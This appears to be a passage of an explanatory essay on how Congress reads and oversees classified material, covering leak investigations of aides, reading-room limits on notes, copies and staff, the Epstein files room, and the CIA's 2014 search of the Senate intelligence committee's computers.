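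Some of the records collected in these searches belonged to aides' spouses, and one member's records included information about the member's spouse and child. The inspector general warned that seeking records based on timing alone could discourage Congress from overseeing the executive branch, because the records can reveal contacts with whistleblowers. Aides who expect a subpoena after every leak also have a reason to read less. In 2023 and 2024 the department changed its policy to require approval from its Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption cases, and advance notice to the attorney general. It did not require prosecutors to try other means first, as they must when seeking reporters' records.

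### The Iran assessment of June 2025

The same sort of evidence led the Trump administration to act against Congress as a whole. After the US struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the president said that the sites had been "obliterated", but a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, suggested that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. The administration posted the assessment late on a Monday on CAPNET, the computer system it uses to share classified information with Congress, according to Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025). The next afternoon, CNN and then the New York Times reported parts of it.

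Administration sources told Axios that the administration planned to limit what it posted on CAPNET. "Almost as soon as we put the information on CAPNET, it leaks," one of them said. But Good Morning America reported that the administration had not publicly alleged that CAPNET was the source, and the FBI was still investigating. The gap of less than a day is weak evidence, as the timing in 2017 was, because the agency's own staff and other officials could have had the assessment before Congress did.

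Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, guessed that the leak came "probably from this body", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan trust over national security breaks down following Iran strikes*. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House intelligence committee and a former FBI agent, said in Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) that briefers were often afraid to speak honestly because they did not trust Congress to keep quiet. If he is right, a reputation for leaking can lead briefers to withhold information from Congress, whether or not Congress deserves that reputation.

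The committee's two leaders were more careful. In a joint letter to the attorney general and the FBI director, Crawford and Himes (2025) wrote that they knew of "no evidence suggesting who was the source". They called for an investigation, promised to review the committee's own controls, and said they expected the agencies to keep sharing classified reports in full and on time, as the law requires. House leaders were discussing tighter limits on members' access, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. French Hill, a Republican on the committee, said "We have significant rules now" and preferred to enforce those.

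It is unclear how far the administration carried out its plan. It did not say at first how much it would withhold, and senators still received a briefing on the strikes that Thursday. Outsiders cannot test whether the limits reduced leaks without knowing what was kept off CAPNET and for how long.

The reasoning behind them did outlast the episode. According to PolitiFact, the administration apparently told no lawmakers before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid in January 2026. Before the Iran strikes it had told Republicans but not Democrats. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Trump explained the silence over Venezuela by saying that "Congress has a tendency to leak". Withholding information briefly while lives are at risk is easy to defend, but that defence does not cover a damage assessment written after the strikes.

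### Penalties

An aide who breaks the rules can lose their job quite quickly, while a member is much harder to punish. The Congressional Research Service describes penalties for House employees that range from a written reprimand to loss of clearance and dismissal. The House Sergeant at Arms investigates, but the member or committee chair who employs the aide typically imposes the penalty. An employer who approved of the leak or arranged it can therefore have a say in the punishment.

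If the Senate's security office finds that an aide's violation was unintentional, it recommends a penalty to the aide's employer or refers the case to the ethics committee. It may refer an intentional violation to the ethics committee, the Justice Department or both.

Rule 9.7 of the Senate intelligence committee, printed in the Congressional Record, forbids members and staff to disclose classified or committee sensitive information outside the committee, even in summary, except as the rule allows. Under Rule 9.8, a breach is grounds for referral to the ethics committee, but the chair and vice chair must first notify the Senate's majority and minority leaders. Because the rule covers committee sensitive material, a senator who disclosed an unclassified draft today, as Leahy did, could face a referral.

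Members of Congress don't hold security clearances, so they can't be punished by losing one. Their chamber can censure them by majority vote or expel them by a two-thirds vote. The Senate censured Timothy Pickering in 1811 for reading confidential documents aloud in open session, and Benjamin Tappan in 1844 for giving a newspaper secret papers about the annexation of Texas. Such punishments are rare, partly because colleagues must vote for them and somebody must first prove who leaked.

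Lack of proof is also the main obstacle to prosecution. The Espionage Act and related laws apply to legislators and aides as well as officials, but prosecutors must prove that a particular person passed on particular information. It is often easier to prove that a suspect lied about talking to a reporter, as Wolfe did.

### The Speech or Debate Clause

Members also have a constitutional protection that officials lack. Under Article I, nobody may question them "in any other Place" about "any Speech or Debate in either House". The Supreme Court applied this to secret papers in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). Senator Mike Gravel had read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Court held that neither a court nor a grand jury could make him answer for this. But it also held that the protection did not cover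 his arrangements with a private publisher, because these were not part of the legislative process.

Members cannot be prosecuted for reading a secret aloud on the House or Senate floor, though their chamber can still expel them. This protection does not cover telephoning a reporter with the same secret.

The Speech or Debate Clause protects aides only when they do something it would cover if the member did it. It covers an aide who helps a senator prepare for a hearing, but not one who gives a document to a journalist. Aides also have no right to speak in the chamber, so they can't disclose the document there as a member could. The protection belongs to the member, who can give it up, and an aide can claim it only on the member's behalf.

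The clause also affects how prosecutors search for leakers. In the second Washington Post case, they limited their Google warrant to the period after the senior aide had left government, to avoid collecting protected material. Their Apple warrant reached back into the aide's time in Congress, so they used a filtering procedure to separate the protected messages.

Many members and aides did not know that prosecutors had requested their phone and account records, so they could not easily raise the clause against the requests. Prosecutors obtained 40 court orders that barred companies from revealing the requests, and extended some for up to four years. In their applications, they did not tell the judges that the records belonged to members of Congress or their staff. In September 2024 the department changed its policy to require prosecutors to tell the judge when such an order would delay notice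 to Congress.

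## Can a legislator oversee without notes, copies or staff?

Limits on how legislators read classified papers may prevent some leaks, but they also make the papers harder to understand and use. An agency can impose four of these limits separately, and each prevents something different, though people often treat them as one. The agency can bar a reader from taking away a copy, taking away notes, bringing an aide, or discussing the papers with anyone afterwards.

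### What each limit prevents

A reader without a copy can't quote the text exactly, show it to someone who remembers it differently, or compare it with next year's version. A copy in the committee's safe is nearly as useful as a personal one, as long as the reader can go back to it.

Without notes, a reader depends on memory, which may be enough for a two-page paper with one surprising claim but not for figures, dates or the exact words of a legal test. Relying on memory is harder over several visits, because the reader has to start again each time. Notes that stay in the room avoid most of these problems, so the House intelligence committee's practice of storing outside readers' notes is much less restrictive than the ban on notes that leaders accepted when they read the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard.

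If staff can't enter the room, the member must do all the reading and spot anything odd without help. A lawyer who has read fifty surveillance applications may notice that a standard paragraph is missing, but a member reading their first probably won't.

A ban on consulting anyone afterwards would hamper even a member who had a perfect copy of the material. The member couldn't ask a lawyer whether a programme is legal, ask an engineer whether it could work as officials describe, or look for colleagues who would vote to change it.

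### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, faced the ban on consultation on July 17, 2003. At a meeting with Vice President Dick Cheney that day, he learned that the NSA was intercepting the international communications of people in the United States without court orders. President Bush had authorised the programme nearly two years earlier, shortly after the September 11 attacks. Rockefeller had been vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee since January, but his staff said that nobody had briefed him about it before the meeting, UPI (2005) reported.

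The same day, he wrote to Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and the programme's secrecy kept him from seeking advice, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Democrats Say They Never OK'd Wiretapping*). He wrote by hand to keep classified information from his own staff, according to Media Matters (2006), a liberal watchdog group. He also put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, as a record of what he had told Cheney.

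Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme and Bush had acknowledged it. In a statement reproduced in AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference* (2005), he said the administration had barred the few legislators it briefed from telling colleagues, including other members of the intelligence committees. He also said his concerns "were never addressed". The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

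Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, wrote that a senator has real tools for exerting power over the executive branch, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". In his statement, printed in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, he said Rockefeller could have talked to him or the other members who knew about the programme, objected to Cheney at one of their many briefings, or proposed legislation. Roberts recalled no objection at those briefings and remembered Rockefeller voicing support, most recently two weeks earlier. Cheney later called the letter "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning it was written for self-protection, and said that nobody in the room had objected, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

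Roberts was right that the ban left Rockefeller free to speak to the others who had been at the briefings, and two and a half years is a long time to keep a serious concern in an envelope. But the alternatives Roberts suggested would not have given Rockefeller what he said he lacked. Roberts was under the same restrictions and could not have lent him a surveillance lawyer, and a bill would have needed votes from senators who had never heard of the programme. It is also doubtful that Roberts would have helped. In February 2006, when the programme was public, Rockefeller proposed that the committee investigate it. He complained in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller’s Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee’s failure to vote* (2006) that Roberts had used a procedural manoeuvre to stop the committee from voting on the proposal.

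The letter does show the value of a written record. The senators remembered the briefings differently, and a page one of them wrote on the day of the briefing is better evidence of his doubts than either senator's memory in 2005. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, said she had also objected in writing but could not produce her letter because it was classified.

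Unlike a note or a copy, an hour with a cleared lawyer might have told Rockefeller whether the programme was lawful, provided that officials had described it fully. Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader, said that his briefings between 2002 and 2004 "omitted key details". An adviser could not make up for such omissions from a second-hand account and would need to read the underlying documents.

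### The surveillance applications of 2018

In early 2018 a few legislators read classified documents with the help of staff and still could not settle an argument about them. The House intelligence committee was examining how the FBI and the Justice Department had persuaded the FISA court to approve surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The department let the committee review more than 1,000 pages in a secure facility. It limited the readers to the chairman and the senior Democrat, or someone each of them chose, with two aides apiece. Trey Gowdy read for the Republicans in place of the chairman, Devin Nunes, and Adam Schiff read for the Democrats. The Justice Department (2018) wrote that three other committees had accepted similar terms.

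Republican staff then wrote a memorandum, House Intelligence Committee Republicans' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Abuses at the Department of Justice* (2018). It accused the FBI and the Justice Department of leaving "material and relevant information" out of all four applications to the court. The committee voted to publish it on January 29. It came out on February 2, after President Trump declassified it, according to Judicial Watch's *Motion for Publication of Transcripts* (2018).

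The department had warned Nunes that his members would be voting on a staff memorandum about papers that "neither you nor most of them have seen". The House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2018) made the same complaint in a rival memorandum and argued that the documents contradicted the Republican account. Most members of the committee could not tell which memorandum was right, so they had to choose between believing Gowdy's side and Schiff's, and they mostly believed their own party.

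Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had read many of the papers too. Nadler (2018) told his chairman that they gave "a very different story" from the Republican memorandum, and asked him to join in seeking access for every member of their committee. But Nadler based the legal rebuttal he sent other Democrats on the Republican memorandum and outside sources. He had seen the best evidence and left it out, presumably because it was classified.

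A charge that a document leaves something out is especially hard to answer from memory. A reader can check whether the document contains a particular sentence by asking to see it, but needs the full text to refute a charge of omission. Only the agency's other files can show whether the missing fact was true and whether officials knew it.

In April 2018 the Justice Department agreed to let every member of the House committee read the Carter Page warrant applications at the department, as TheBlaze's *DOJ just made extraordinary accommodation for Carter Page FISA warrant applications* (2018) reported. About 30 lawmakers eventually did so, though Nunes still had not when The Hill published *Nunes still hasn’t read unredacted FISA documents he requested*. The argument continued because the new readers could not quote the applications either.

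Publication and a much deeper search moved the dispute forward. The Justice Department released redacted versions of the surveillance applications in July 2018. In December 2019 its inspector general, whose staff had gone through the FBI's own files, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance. The Republicans had been right that the applications left out important facts, but a legislator reading them in a secure room could not have proved it to anyone who doubted it.

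Readers who can't quote a source might still settle a dispute if they are known opponents and agree on what it says. A joint statement by Gowdy and Schiff on what the applications contained would have been convincing even without quotations, unlike the two parties' rival memoranda.

### Three million pages on four computers

The Justice Department's reading room for the Epstein files is a good test of what happens when members of Congress must read a very large archive alone. It is not an intelligence facility, however, and the department withheld nothing there on grounds of national defence or foreign policy. The files come from investigations of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender who died in prison in 2019, and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. A law signed in November 2025 required the department to publish them. By January 30, 2026, the department had released nearly 3.5 million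 pages, many with redactions, according to its letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026).

From February 9, members could read the released files on department computers without the public redactions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the room was open from nine to six on weekdays, and that members had to book 24 hours ahead and leave their electronic devices outside. They could take handwritten notes but no electronic copies, and their staff could not read the files, according to Newsday (2026). Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026) complained in March that members could write only on loose sheets that the department supplied, not on printouts of the public versions. That rule made redactions harder to check, because the obvious method is to mark up the public page while reading the full one.

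In an earlier letter, of February 13, the same three Democrats calculated that members would need more than seven years to check the redactions. The letter, from the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026), assumed 3 million pages and four computers, with a member at each one for every minute the room was open. It gave no reading speed, but the other figures imply one. Nine hours a day, five days a week, comes to 2,340 hours a year without holidays. At 45 pages an hour, or 80 seconds a page, the sum is:

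- 3,000,000 pages ÷ 45 pages an hour = about 66,700 hours of reading;
- 66,700 hours ÷ 4 computers = about 16,700 hours at each computer;
- 16,700 hours ÷ 2,340 hours a year = about 7.1 years.

The March letter put the time at "at least 7.5 years" for 3.5 million pages, which implies a slightly faster 50 pages an hour. At 45 pages an hour, with a computer for each reader, the time changes with the number of readers and pages as follows:

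| Pages | 4 readers | 20 readers | 500 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 7.1 years | 1.4 years | 3 weeks |
| 300,000 | 37 weeks | 7 weeks | 1.5 days |
| 30,000 | 3.7 weeks | 3.7 days | 1.3 hours |

The department itself used roughly 500 people for its first review of the files, but one reader could get through the 1,000 or so pages from 2018 in about 22 hours.

The seven-year estimate assumes that members use all four computers all day, every working day, which no member could do. If members filled a tenth of those hours, the reading would take 71 years. Staff could fill the rest, but it would still take seven years because only four people can use the computers at a time. An archive of this size therefore needs both more computers and more people allowed to use them. The three Democrats asked for both in March, requesting computers on Capitol grounds and access for selected aides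 from four committees.

The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because a member who wanted to know how often the department had redacted too much could read a random sample instead of every page. If 1 per cent of pages had improper redactions, 300 random pages would include at least one such page about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and reading them would take less than seven hours. The department's own second-level reviewers also checked samples. But sampling is a poor way to find a few important pages. If only ten pages in 3 million mattered, a sample of 300 would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of them. Sampling also doesn't cover pages outside the database, and the Democrats could not check the department's claim that most of what it had held back was duplicates.

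Searching for particular names or subjects works better if the reader knows what to look for. Representatives Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie, who had sponsored the law, found six redacted names in about two hours on the first day. The department removed those redactions that night, and Khanna read the names aloud on the House floor the next day. The department then said that some of the men were "completely random people" from an old FBI lineup, according to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*. Four of the six names appeared in only one document in the archive. An aide with an afternoon to search the database for each name might have noticed that before Khanna spoke, though the department's own staff evidently did not notice it before they unmasked the names.

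Other members read less. Jamie Raskin read about 30 or 40 files, according to The Irish Times' *US justice department accused of cover-up after lawmakers view unredacted Epstein files* (2026). Friedman (2026) wrote that another member found more than 200 pages completely blacked out. Department personnel, the only people in the room she could ask, told her that this was "how the FBI sent them over".

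Even so, the visits were useful. In November 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee published a report criticising the release. The report relied on members who had read the unredacted files to identify the recipient of one of Epstein's emails, whose name the department had blacked out, according to Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

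The Justice Department's main reason for its limits was the privacy of Epstein's victims, which is a serious concern. A lawyer for some of them said that the public release had already exposed the names of nearly 100 women. This justifies keeping phones and electronic copies out of members' hands. Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"* (2026) reported that the department also cited victims' privacy when Democrats discovered that it was logging members' searches.

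Privacy is a weaker reason for excluding staff. In its January letter, the department invited members to view the files "personally", subject to confidentiality undertakings, but did not explain why aides could not sign the same ones. More than 500 people have already worked on the files, so letting in twenty aides would add little risk, even though the department cannot discipline aides as it can its own reviewers. The table suggests how much more of the files could be read with the aides' help.

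### Which limits cost most

When a document is short, the ban on consulting anyone does the most harm. An attentive member can remember the substance of a few pages, but rereading them won't teach the member surveillance law. An agency worried about leaks could keep the paper, forbid copies, and still let each leader discuss it with one named, cleared adviser, preferably one who had also read it. That would have helped Rockefeller more than a photocopy. When the dispute is about the wording itself, as it was in 2018, the lack of a copy does more harm than the lack of an adviser, because even an expert who has read the document can then offer only an opinion.

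When an archive is large, excluding staff hampers oversight the most, especially if there are few places to read. Excluding notes is the next most harmful restriction, because readers searching for months need an index of what they have found and where, as the Senate intelligence committee's staff did in their long study of CIA detention. Copies of the whole archive matter much less. Once staff have found the few dozen pages that support a conclusion, the committee needs copies of those, but the agency can keep the other 3 million pages.

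## Who controls the computers and records when an agency provides the room?

An agency that keeps a large archive in its own building usually provides the computers too, so readers write their notes and drafts on the agency's machines. The best-documented example is the Senate intelligence committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, under which the agency had held terrorism suspects in secret prisons since 2002. From 2009 the committee's staff read millions of pages at a CIA facility in northern Virginia. They had notes, printers, a search tool and years to work, far more than members of Congress later had for the Epstein files, but the CIA ran the network they used.

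### Why both sides accepted a CIA building

The study grew out of a December 2007 New York Times report that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. The agency's director then offered the committee the written cables describing those interrogations, and two committee aides spent many months reading them at the CIA. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, had just become the committee's chairman. In a later speech on the Senate floor, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, Feinstein (2014) recalled that the aides' findings were "chilling" and far harsher than what the CIA had told the committee. On March 5, 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review.

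The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, President Obama's first CIA director, offered a reading room in a CIA building instead. The CIA thought it could protect the files properly only on its own premises, because there were so many of them and they contained the real names of CIA officers and informants, the locations of the secret prisons and details of help from foreign governments.

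The committee threatened to subpoena the unredacted files, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), and the agency decided that a deal was better than a long court case. Under the deal, the committee's staff could read the full text without waiting for a judge, while the CIA would keep the originals and could check each document before the staff saw it.

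Feinstein and Christopher Bond, the committee's Republican vice chairman, set out the terms in a letter to Panetta on June 2, 2009, which the ACLU's *Joint Appendix* (2015) reproduces among the papers of a later lawsuit:

- Every committee member could read the files, along with up to 15 staff, the staff directors and the committee's lawyers. Staff had to sign nondisclosure agreements and attend a CIA security briefing.
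- The CIA would provide a stand-alone computer system with a network drive for the committee. Only the CIA's information technology (IT) personnel could enter the system, and they could not share anything from it with colleagues unless the committee agreed.
- Whatever the staff wrote belonged to the committee, even while it sat on a CIA computer. The CIA could not copy it or use it for any purpose without the committee's permission.
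- If staff wanted a CIA document in their Senate offices, they had to request a redacted version in writing. They could not take CIA documents out of the building without the agency's agreement.
- Staff could take out their own notes and drafts once these no longer named junior CIA officers, foreign partners or prison sites. If a draft did contain such details, the CIA would remove them or replace them with agreed code names.

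Panetta replied two days later. He agreed that only IT staff would have access to the committee's drive unless the committee or its staff authorised others, according to *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate* by VICE News, which obtained the letter in a lawsuit. He added that other CIA staff would need to use the rest of the network to load and organise documents. The two staffs would settle any remaining security concerns together. Neither investigation of the later dispute found a final agreement signed by both sides.

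Within months, the CIA and the committee disagreed about the terms. The CIA asked to review all staff notes based on the interrogation files before the notes left the building, not just those with protected names. The committee refused in September 2009 because its staff needed to write about strategy without showing their work to the executive branch.

### One server with two sides

The CIA called the system RDINet, after "rendition, detention and interrogation". Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who examined the released files for VICE News, described it as one large file server with different permissions for different users. Committee staff and CIA staff could each open their own files and a shared folder. The committee's drive was therefore separate only as long as the permissions worked. The CIA board acknowledged that the two sides had agreed on a walled-off, stand-alone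 network, and that the agency had not built one because it wanted to share documents easily.

Documents reached the staff slowly because the CIA hired contractors to read each page several times, looking for anything irrelevant to the study and anything over which the president might claim executive privilege. Feinstein complained that fully cleared committee staff had to wait while contractors who would not otherwise have had access to the files reviewed them. The staff eventually received 6.2 million pages without an index, so they asked the CIA for a search tool. They also printed important documents or saved copies on their own drive.

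The CIA monitored the whole network, including the committee's side, as it did its other systems. A banner at each login warned users that the agency might monitor them and that they had "no expectation of privacy". The monitoring had some justification. In December 2009 it detected activity by a staffer who later had to leave the team, though the released report blacks out what the activity was. In May 2010 another staffer tried to get around a block on printing a sensitive document.

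Staff who clicked through the banner had agreed to some monitoring, but the warning was the agency's standard text. It did not explain how monitoring fitted with the committee's ownership of its drafts and emails, or who at the CIA could read the resulting records. The CIA board itself thought staff might not have known how much the monitoring captured.

### The documents that disappeared in 2010

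In May 2010 committee staff noticed they could no longer open some documents they had already received. According to Feinstein, CIA personnel at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed IT contractors for acting on their own, and finally said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied giving the order. She eventually learned that the CIA had withdrawn roughly 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May.

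The CIA board later put the number at 926 documents and dated the removals to May. It said the CIA had mixed them in with the committee's files by mistake, before anyone had checked them for executive privilege. The White House then checked them, and the CIA returned most of them but withheld those the White House considered privileged.

An agency handling millions of pages will release some by mistake, and can reasonably want them back. But the CIA decided alone that it had made a mistake, and took the documents back without telling the committee. A staffer objected that documents on the committee's side now belonged to the committee, even if the CIA had put them there in error. The June 2009 letter had settled who owned the staff's writing, but the board found no guidance on when a CIA document became the committee's.

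Feinstein complained to the White House counsel, who agreed that the CIA should not remove documents again without notice. The agency's head of congressional affairs apologised on May 17. Feinstein thought the counsel had also promised to end unauthorised access to the committee's side of the network, but CIA lawyers believed they could still check whether a particular CIA document was on it. The White House sometimes asked for such checks before claiming privilege, and committee staff asked for them too. In January 2011, for example, a staffer asked a CIA officer to search the committee's side for documents that seemed to be missing.

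### The Panetta Review

Panetta had also asked his officers to summarise what they were giving to the committee. Their drafts, known as the Panetta Review, apparently acknowledged serious wrongdoing by the CIA. The agency marked them as internal and privileged, and stopped the work in 2010. The CIA Inspector General linked the decision to stop to a Justice Department inquiry into the detention programme, while American officials told VICE News that the CIA stopped because the findings were so damaging.

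On November 9, 2010, Daniel Jones, the study's main author, found the drafts with the search tool. Feinstein said she did not know whether the CIA had released them deliberately or by accident, or whether a whistleblower had. Weaver's simpler explanation is that the search tool could read the whole server, and a faulty setting let it show documents from the CIA's side to committee staff. The CIA board also found that the tool had given staff access to protected documents until the agency fixed it in April 2013.

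The evidence that staff knowingly got round a barrier is weak. A CIA security team concluded that someone had gone directly to the folder and copied its contents, but a contractor on the team could not explain how that person had learned where the folder was. Committee staff had warned the CIA about the tool in November 2012 because it was also indexing their own work. emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), an account of the Inspector General's report, treats this warning as evidence against the claim that staff had been exploiting the flaw.

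The staff kept copies of the drafts, as they did with other important documents. At some point, Feinstein said, most of the originals disappeared from the files they could access. The drafts became much more important in June 2013, when the CIA sent its official response to the committee's study and disputed several conclusions that the Panetta Review had supported. Staff then took a printed portion of the drafts to the committee's safe in the Hart Senate Office Building.

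Feinstein defended this as lawful. She argued that the CIA had already destroyed videotapes and withdrawn documents, so the committee had to protect its copy. Staff had blacked out the sensitive names, as CIA reviewers would have done, and had carried the pages securely. She also rejected the claim that the drafts were outside the study's scope because CIA officers had written them after January 2009, the agency's cut-off for relevant documents. She said the committee's requests had no end date.

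Her argument about the law may be right, but the staff broke the committee's own terms. The letter she signed in 2009 required the CIA's agreement before a CIA document left the building. She appealed to "the spirit of the agreements", which was to protect names, but their wording also gave the agency a say in what was removed. The committee exempted itself from that requirement because it feared, with good reason, that the drafts would disappear.

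### Three searches in January 2014

In late 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for a complete copy of the Panetta Review. The agency refused on January 8, 2014, after the White House counsel's office confirmed that the drafts were privileged. By then a CIA lawyer suspected that the committee's staff already had them, because the committee had asked for the review by name, its draft report contained wording similar to the review's, and a staffer had mentioned having "seen the real response". The lawyer began to investigate without asking the committee.

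The CIA board divided what followed into three "looks". In the first, on about January 9, an IT officer searched the network for filenames containing the initials of the drafts. None were in the database of documents the CIA had approved for the staff. A wider search using administrator privileges found them on the drive where the committee's majority staff kept their work. The board found no evidence that anyone opened the staff's own writing at this stage.

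The second look began within a day or so, when the lawyer asked the CIA's computer monitoring team to check its records for who had opened or printed the drafts. The lawyer told the team to examine only the folder containing the drafts, and insisted that this was "not a fishing expedition" into the committee's files.

John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, ordered a halt on the evening of January 14. The next day he told Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican, about the search and proposed a joint investigation. Feinstein objected to any further CIA investigation of the committee's network, saying it threatened the separation of powers.

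The CIA's Office of Security went ahead with the third look despite Brennan's order, searching all the majority staff's emails on the network for keywords and reading some of them. The CIA board counted five emails and judged none of them important. Accounts differ on why the order did not stop the search. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes a security official who asked Brennan's office for approval and went ahead without waiting for it. Two weeks later, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) described the Office of Security as unaware of the order. The board, citing the Inspector General's full report, wrote that the official thought the order applied only to the joint investigation.

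On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and Feinstein said the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times. She called his referral "a potential effort to intimidate this staff". The Inspector General had already referred the CIA's conduct to the department. The department opened no criminal investigation of either side.

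### Why the two investigations disagreed

The CIA's case rested on its duty to protect secrets. In a letter to Feinstein, Brennan wrote that staff might have improperly obtained or kept sensitive documents on a CIA network. If an agency finds a protected file in the wrong place, it needs to know whether its security has failed. The staff had consented to monitoring, IT officers had searched the committee's side before, and a false accusation against the Senate would have been very embarrassing. The lawyer therefore had some reason to check the facts first.

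Feinstein replied that the CIA could simply have asked. She thought the search might have violated the separation of powers, the Speech or Debate Clause, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, a computer crime law and the executive order that bars the CIA from searches inside the United States. It is hard for a committee to investigate an agency that can read the committee's drafts and emails.

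The CIA Inspector General, David Buckley, largely agreed with her in July 2014. Brennan then appointed an accountability board, which cleared the five employees that December.

| Issue | Inspector General | Accountability board |
|---|---|---|
| The 2009 terms | The letters created a "common understanding" that only IT administrators could enter the committee's drive, to maintain it | The two sides meant to protect the staff's work but never agreed what to do about a suspected breach |
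| The two lawyers and three IT officers | All five acted improperly | All five acted reasonably and deserved no punishment |
| Brennan's role in the second look | No evidence that he ordered it or knew of it when it began | The lawyer reasonably believed that Brennan wanted it |
| The IT officers' first interviews | They lacked candour | The evidence did not support this, partly because investigators had kept poor records |
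| The report to the Justice Department | It had no factual basis and relied on inaccurate information from the lawyers | The security team had supplied the facts independently |

On the main question, the Inspector General has the better argument. The board relied heavily on the lack of a signed agreement. Its account of Panetta's reply quoted his point that CIA staff would need to use the wider network, but left out his promise that only IT staff would have access to the committee's drive. With that promise included, the two letters are fairly clear that IT officers could enter the drive but could not tell the agency's lawyers what was on it unless the committee agreed.

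The board was right that neither letter explained what should happen after a suspected breach. It also reasonably argued that earlier searches had made the practice seem normal. But a search for a missing document at a staffer's request is very different from a secret search for evidence against the staff.

Neither investigation examined whether the committee's staff had behaved properly. The Inspector General found that the CIA lacked a factual basis for accusing them of a crime, but did not clear them of breaking the 2009 terms. The board's independence is also open to doubt, because Brennan had chosen its members and his own instructions were part of the dispute.

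According to VICE News, Brennan first denied that the search had happened. In July 2014 he drafted a written apology accepting that his officers' access had been improper, but he sent a different letter without the apology. He did apologise to Feinstein and Chambliss in person.

### Who owned the finished report

The full report was 6,963 pages long. The committee published a summary of more than 500 pages in December 2014 and sent the full version, still classified, to the president and several agencies. The ACLU had sued for the full report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request records from federal agencies but not from Congress. The case depended on whether the report had become an agency record once the agencies had copies.

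The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it had not. Writing for the court in *ACLU v. CIA*, Edwards (2016) explained that FOIA applies only if an agency controls a document, not merely possesses it. When the document comes from Congress, judges ask whether Congress clearly showed that it meant to keep control. The June 2009 letter showed that intent because it covered final reports and had no time limit. The court had ruled the other way in an earlier case about Senate letters to the CIA and the FBI, because nothing on the letters or in the way the Senate sent them showed that intent.

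The ACLU argued that Feinstein gave up control of the report in December 2014, when she urged President Obama to let agencies use it widely in training, "as you see fit". The court ruled that permission to use a report inside the government does not include permission to publish it. The ACLU asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the ruling stood.

The CIA won in court by relying on a letter that its own accountability board had treated as too incomplete to settle who could enter the committee's drive. In January 2015, a week after the agency released the board's findings, its head of congressional affairs quoted the letter to the trial court, including the passage that barred the CIA from using the committee's records without permission. Yet the CIA's Office of Security had read staff emails, which its team had reconstructed at least partly from the agency's monitoring records. Senator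 Ron Wyden, a member of the committee, had pointed to this tension in his office's *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (2014), where he noted that the CIA had already told a court that the staff's work was "the property of the Committee".

The committee owned the report but could not publish it freely, because it was full of classified information. In April 2014 the committee voted to send only the summary for declassification, and then negotiated with the executive branch for eight months over what to black out. Among other things, they argued over whether the summary could identify CIA officers by pseudonyms. The committee chose to negotiate rather than try its procedure for publishing over the president's objection.

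Ownership of the report also passed to the committee's next chairman. Richard Burr, a Republican, took over in January 2015 and asked Obama to return every copy of the full report. Feinstein asked Obama to keep them. In June 2017 the Trump administration began returning copies at Burr's request (Reuters, *Trump administration moves to keep full CIA 'torture' report secret*, 2017). The CIA and ODNI were among the agencies that returned theirs (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Vice Chairman Warner on Intelligence Agencies Returning Copies of Torture Report*, 2017). At least one copy remained in Obama's presidential archive.

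The returns probably affected FOIA requests less than the news coverage suggested, because the court had already ruled that FOIA did not cover the agencies' copies. But the returns ended any chance that officials at those agencies would learn from the full report, as Feinstein had intended. The written claim of ownership kept the study out of the CIA's control, but it did not stop the committee's later leaders from taking the copies back.

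### How to build the room differently

Feinstein thought the 2010 removals could not have happened if her staff had worked in the Senate. She was probably right, but the CIA might then have fought the subpoena, and the staff might have waited years for unredacted files. The actual arrangement let them read a very large amount of material and finish a report that the CIA disliked. Its worst failures came from details of the network's design, which the two sides could have changed without moving the files.

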